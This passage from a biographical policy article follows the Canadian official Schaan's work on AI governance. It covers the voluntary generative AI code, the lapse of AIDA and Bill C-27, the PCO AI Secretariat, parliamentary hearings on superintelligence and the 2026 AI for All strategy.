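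He said that the G7's digital ministers had recommended work on generative AI that spring and that the group's leaders took it up in Hiroshima. The United States then obtained commitments from its largest developers. Canada wanted its own safeguards because the technology could already cause harm and AIDA's regulations were still some way off. The department held round tables with companies deploying these systems and spoke to academics and civil society groups. Early supporters included the Canadian AI companies Cohere and Coveo, as well as BlackBerry and OpenText.

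Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked how much of the code would end up in regulation. Schaan said the code was a "bridge" until regulation was in place and would not itself become regulation. Its main headings matched those of the AIDA companion document, so companies that started assessing risks and being more open about their systems would find it easier to comply later.

His account shows he knew the work closely and suggests his sector helped run it, but he spoke throughout of what "we" had done. The code depended on companies choosing to sign it. When Masse asked whether any part of the industry was missing, Schaan did not identify a gap but said the department remained open to discussion.

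Schaan's work on the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence is less well documented. Canada and France led the creation of this body, which began in 2020 and brings governments and experts together on responsible AI. The Logic reported in July 2024 that Schaan had run Canada's involvement in the partnership while at ISED, but did not say when he took this on or what he did.

### The end of Bill C-27

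The government produced the full AIDA amendments on November 28, 2023. In a document on Canada Commons, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that the committee planned only five hearings on AIDA after that.

Witnesses disagreed about whether to repair the bill or start again. Quaid and her colleague Céline Castets-Renard wanted clearer duties but thought Canada should not delay. Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, thought AIDA was better than no law but asked for much stronger rules. He wanted to ban the development of models above a certain level of computing power unless developers could prove that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. In April 2024 a joint letter, published by Canada Commons (2024), asked the government to send AIDA back for meaningful consultation and called the committee's study rushed and confusing.

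By then the committee was about to vote on individual provisions, with voting scheduled to begin on April 8, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *INDU Committee Meeting* (2024). Clause 2 alone, which contained the text of the entire new privacy law, had 156 proposed amendments, according to the chair's remarks on openparliament.ca.

The first amendment would have renamed the bill's schedule to make room for a second one listing high-impact AI systems. Brad Vis, a Conservative, asked whether Justice or Industry had written that list. In an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, Schaan said the two departments had worked on the amendments together. Williams asked why members had to deal with the schedules first, and Schaan replied that the committee had decided to go through the bill in order.

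Schaan was still answering questions on clause 2 in late May, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. He left for the Privy Council Office in July. That autumn, his former superior, Bilodeau, defended the proposed privacy tribunal before the committee, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

The committee never voted on AIDA. On January 6, 2025, the Governor General ended the parliamentary session on Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's advice, and Bill C-27 lapsed. PIPEDA remained in force, and the regulations meant to follow the voluntary code lost their legal basis.

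## The Privy Council Office and the return to ISED, since 2024

Schaan became deputy secretary to the Cabinet for artificial intelligence on July 29, 2024, appointed by Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. He returned to PCO, where he had once been a director, to set up a new AI Secretariat.

By then several departments had AI programs. ISED funded research and computing, for example, while the Treasury Board Secretariat set rules for the government's use of AI. The Logic reported that many deputy secretaries at PCO dealt with the mechanics of government, but the Liberals had added some to manage issues involving several departments, such as clean growth and emergency preparedness. Schaan's appointment suggested that they now saw AI as another such issue.

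The departments kept their own budgets and legal powers, which makes the secretariat's results hard to separate from theirs.

### The AI Secretariat

In *The State of Digital Policy in Canada*, a keynote and interview at a Canadian Internet Society forum in November 2024, Schaan said the secretariat existed because there was a huge amount of AI activity in the economy and the government that might add up to very little without coordination.

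Schaan said, "We weren't created to be neutral about AI." The government had started from the view that AI could do fundamental good, and the secretariat's job was to help Canada lead in developing and using it. An office with that job could still work on safety but was unlikely to advise the government against promoting AI.

In Global Government Forum's *Boosting productivity with AI* (2025), an interview published that January, Schaan named five areas of work and described his plans for the year:

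| Area | Plans for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Adoption and productivity | Large "signature" projects, tools for the government's internal operations, and a pilot course for public service executives |
| Literacy, skills and jobs | Teach Canadians about AI and help employers find people with AI skills |
| Infrastructure | Support a $2 billion program to give researchers and companies more computing power |
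| Safety and security | Reduce risks, partly by working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| International cooperation | Support Canada's G7 presidency and connect work abroad to needs at home |

Schaan named the secretariat's creation as its main achievement of 2024, which was reasonable after five months. The public record does not show which of these plans the secretariat carried out, including whether the executive course went ahead, or whether the secretariat continued after he moved to ISED in 2025.

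The government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in November 2024 with an initial $50 million. Schaan later told senators that it studied the risks of the most advanced AI systems, including deepfakes, cyberattacks, malicious use and alignment problems, in which a system does not act as people intend. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs part of CAISI's work. Schaan has often explained what CAISI does, but no source shows that he ran it or chose its research.

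### Trust and risk

Schaan said in the keynote that Canadians trusted AI less than people in any other G7 country. He described a cycle in which people do not trust AI because they have few good examples of its use, organizations then avoid the risk of adopting it, and no new examples appear. He wanted to break the cycle by starting with uses that could bring obvious benefits quickly.

Schaan compared AI to air travel. Passengers do not check the screws on a plane before they board, because they have seen enough planes land safely and assume that the right standards are in place. But airlines have to follow binding safety rules, and independent investigators examine crashes. Canada had no comparable system for AI, and Bill C-27, which would have created some binding rules, lapsed six weeks later.

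When the interviewer asked how policy could keep up with technology, Schaan mostly described what slowed it down. He said politicians were reluctant to pass a law containing only general principles and leave the rest to industry codes, because they did not trust the companies. He also said he had once had to write "arguably fake regulations" to show what would follow from a bill he did not name.

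Companies, for their part, liked laws based on principles until the laws came with fines, and then they wanted to know exactly what to do. Schaan had run into this objection while trying to modernize PIPEDA.

He also said that AIDA began after the government's first privacy bill, when a new minister pressed for a response to AI harms that a privacy law could not easily address because they did not necessarily involve personal information. Schaan did not say who designed AIDA.

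Schaan also discussed problems with the government's own adoption of AI. He said people complain when renewing a passport is harder than booking a tire change online, but become wary if a faster service means sharing their personal information with outside companies. In the January interview, he criticized the government for too often treating all risks as equal, then compensating by adopting new technology on a small scale with no room to grow.

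Ranking risks makes sense for internal tools, where a mistake may do little harm, but it is harder to accept more risk in services the public relies on. At a committee hearing in 2026, Conservative member Michael Barrett cited the tax agency's chatbot, which he said had cost $18 million and given wrong information 66% of the time. Schaan's plan to start partly with back-office work would have avoided some of that danger.

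### Supporting a minister without a department

Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025 and made Evan Solomon Canada's first AI minister that May. On June 20, Carney announced that Schaan would support Solomon directly (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney announces changes in the senior ranks*, 2025). ISED's biography of Schaan dates the assignment to July. The announcement includes start dates for other officials but not for Schaan, so he may have begun the work in July.

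Solomon is responsible for the development agency for southern Ontario, but he has no AI department. Most of the officials who work on his policies are at ISED, which also serves the industry minister. Policy Options reported that ministers in this position were getting senior officials who essentially served as their deputy ministers. Carney gave the secretary of state for nature similar support, from an associate deputy minister in the fisheries department.

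In such a role, an official advises the minister and makes sure the department's staff carry out the minister's decisions. Schaan began this work from outside ISED, and a 2025 Ivey Business School biography still listed him at PCO after Carney had assigned him to Solomon. In October 2025 he became associate deputy minister at ISED, which put him in the same department as the staff Solomon depended on. ISED's biography still listed him under that title in June 2026, and no later change is known.

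Schaan's work extends beyond AI. He told the House ethics committee in 2026 that he was also director of investments under the Investment Canada Act, which the government uses to review foreign investments.

### The ethics committee and superintelligence

The House ethics committee had invited Solomon 11 times, according to its chair, and wanted him for two hours on February 5, 2026, but he stayed for one. The House of Commons transcript shows that members then argued over a motion on access to government records, leaving about 20 minutes for Schaan.

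Shuvaloy Majumdar, a Conservative, asked how Canada could set firm limits on authoritarian uses of AI without adopting European-style regulation, which he said killed innovation. Schaan pointed to safety research, international standards and the voluntary code for generative AI. He also said it was an "open debate" whether good results required a general AI law, because existing regulators could do a lot within their own fields. Officials who examine medical devices, for example, could learn to judge the safety of devices that use AI.

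Less than two years earlier, Schaan had been explaining a general AI law to another committee. The change reflects the government's position and may not reflect his own view. He had also called the voluntary code a bridge to regulation in 2023, but now presented it as useful in itself.

In his other example, he said privacy law could ensure that people learn which personal information an automated system used to make a decision about them. This example was weaker because the government's privacy bills had failed, so the protection still depended largely on a new law.

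Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois pressed both witnesses on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. He asked Solomon whether he would recommend pausing its development. Solomon had already said that leading researchers disagreed about the danger. Thériault replied that they disagreed about how much time was left, not about whether there was a risk. Solomon responded to the question about a pause by citing the government's $50 million investment in CAISI and its work with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher who has warned about advanced AI.

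Thériault then told Schaan that a previous witness, Andrea Miotti of the advocacy group ControlAI, wanted Canada to ban the development of superintelligence on its soil and lay the groundwork for an international treaty. He asked for Schaan's position.

Schaan neither supported nor rejected a ban. He pointed to CAISI and to a safety subcommittee of the government's AI advisory council, and said the department had a good relationship with LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit research organization. He also cited Bengio's conclusion that there was no consensus on the future of AI and that governments and societies would determine it. This could equally support Thériault, because a treaty is one way for governments to do so.

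When Thériault asked what the government was doing in practice, Schaan was more specific. Canada belonged to an international network of AI safety institutes and led the network's research on the risks of synthetic content. It also had an agreement with Germany that included safety research, and it supported LawZero. These measures could help governments understand advanced AI but would not stop a company from building it.

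Schaan's answer left unclear whether the government was considering a ban. As an official, he could not have endorsed one that the minister had not adopted, but he could have said whether it was under consideration.

When Thériault also asked about his background, Schaan said that he had developed Canada's first regulatory approach to AI while he was director general of the Marketplace Framework Policy Branch, and had helped establish the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. This is one of his most direct public claims about his own work, but he left that job in January 2020, more than two years before the government introduced AIDA. He may have meant earlier policy work, or he may have conflated two posts in a short answer.

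### Sovereignty and computing power

The same hearing showed how hard it was to define Canadian control over AI. Conservative member Michael Cooper criticized a $240 million federal investment in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer. He said the money had gone on to CoreWeave, an American company, to build and run a data centre. Solomon did not dispute CoreWeave's involvement, but said the government had invested in a Canadian company with Canadian jobs and intellectual property.

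Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, later asked Schaan how Canada could protect its digital sovereignty. He said that Canada could not own every part of the AI supply chain, since the leading chip makers were elsewhere. It should build strength in areas such as data centres, research and AI products for health care and energy, and buy other parts abroad. His answer was realistic, but he did not say which parts had to be Canadian, which was the subject of Cooper's complaint.

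According to the Senate of Canada, Schaan told its social affairs committee on February 25, as it began a study of AI, that Canada lagged behind many G7 countries in high-performance computing. The government's $2 billion program set aside $1 billion for public supercomputers, $700 million to help AI companies grow and $300 million to lower computing costs for smaller businesses. In January, the government had also invited proposals for large data centres to serve Canadian customers.

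Schaan told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that the Criminal Code, PIPEDA and laws for particular industries already offered some protection, and that Solomon intended to modernize PIPEDA to deal with privacy risks from AI. The committee tabled its interim report, *Fuelled by Technology, Powered by Humanity* (2026), on June 18, two weeks after the government released its new AI strategy.

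### AI for All

The government had consulted the public before writing the strategy, which it had not done for AIDA. Its 30-day "sprint" in 2025 drew about 11,300 submissions, and a task force of 28 experts wrote separate reports. But 160 academics, lawyers and organizations signed a letter objecting to the short deadline, the leading survey questions and the lack of human rights representatives on the task force.

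Thériault raised the letter at the ethics committee and objected to the government's use of AI to analyze the submissions. Solomon said that AI had cut the work from at least eight months to eight days, that people had also taken part in the analysis, and that his team had read all the task force reports. His reply explains the speed but does not address the complaint about leading questions, which would have affected the submissions however the government analyzed them.

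Carney launched the strategy in Toronto on June 4, 2026. The government aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). It also hopes for $200 billion in economic growth and 250,000 new jobs within five years.

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* is based on an argument much like the one Schaan made in 2024, that people will not use AI unless they trust it. The strategy cites a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy.

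The main safety measures are:

- A new consumer privacy law that would recognize privacy as a fundamental right, protect children's information and restrict "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses personal data to set the price a customer sees.
- Online safety laws, including rules for chatbots.
- $50 million for CAISI to track new risks, conduct research and evaluate AI models openly.
- Work on ways to show people when they are dealing with AI, such as watermarks on AI-generated content.
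- A certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products.

These measures include neither a general AI law to replace AIDA nor a ban on superintelligence. The government does promise to work with leading AI companies and other countries on threats from advanced systems, and to support Canadian research on AI models designed to be safe. The strategy gives LawZero as an example of that research.

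Schaan told senators in February that "we" were finalizing the strategy. As the senior official supporting Solomon, he was very likely closely involved in preparing it, but no source shows which parts he proposed or wrote.

Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page AI strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts*. Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, reported that the strategy had arrived after months of delay, although Solomon had told the ethics committee in February that he was working almost two years ahead of schedule.

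The criticism is fair for the safety measures. The strategy gives target years for business adoption, new jobs and a supercomputer, but not for the privacy law, the online safety laws or the certification program. Its expected results include the jobs AI might create but no estimate of the jobs it might eliminate, although the government promises to track the effects on workers.

Solomon argued for wider use of AI in a July interview with the technology news site BetaKit. Nichols (2026) reports in *Q&A* that Solomon considered AI a foundational technology and thought Canada needed digital alternatives under its own control. These views are reasons to want a strategy like this one, but they do not establish the missing dates.

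Friesen (2026) reported in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy* that Solomon launched the promised literacy program in September, with $13 million and free courses for up to one million post-secondary students. The courses also target more than 50,000 schoolteachers, while the strategy had promised to train just over 3,000. In October, Carney named a new council of researchers, executives, investors and public-sector leaders to advise the government on AI, according to Kervin (2026) in *Carney names new council to advise Ottawa on AI*.

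### Several laws in place of one

After AIDA failed, the government divided the legal work among several ministers. Solomon described the division to the ethics committee in February 2026:

| Problem | Government's approach | Minister responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Bill C-16 would make it a crime to share them without consent | Justice |
| Cyberattacks | Bill C-8 would strengthen cybersecurity | Public safety |
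| Misuse of personal data | A new privacy bill | AI and digital innovation |
| Harms on social media | Measures still under study | Heritage |

Separate bills let Parliament consider each problem separately, so a dispute over one need not delay the others. But a bill can still combine unrelated measures. Barrett said Conservatives supported the deepfake provisions in Bill C-16 but opposed the part on mandatory prison sentences, and he asked the government to split the bill. Solomon agreed to pass the request to the justice minister.

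This approach could also leave gaps. AIDA would have covered high-impact systems in many industries. Under the new approach, a system that involves no personal data, crime or online harm might fall only under the rules for its industry, if there are any.

The privacy bill appears to have come after the strategy. AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada* lists Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, as introduced at first reading in the House of Commons. Judging by its title, it is the consumer privacy law promised in AI for All. If so, it is the government's third attempt since 2020 to replace or overhaul PIPEDA's privacy rules, after Bills C-11 and C-27.
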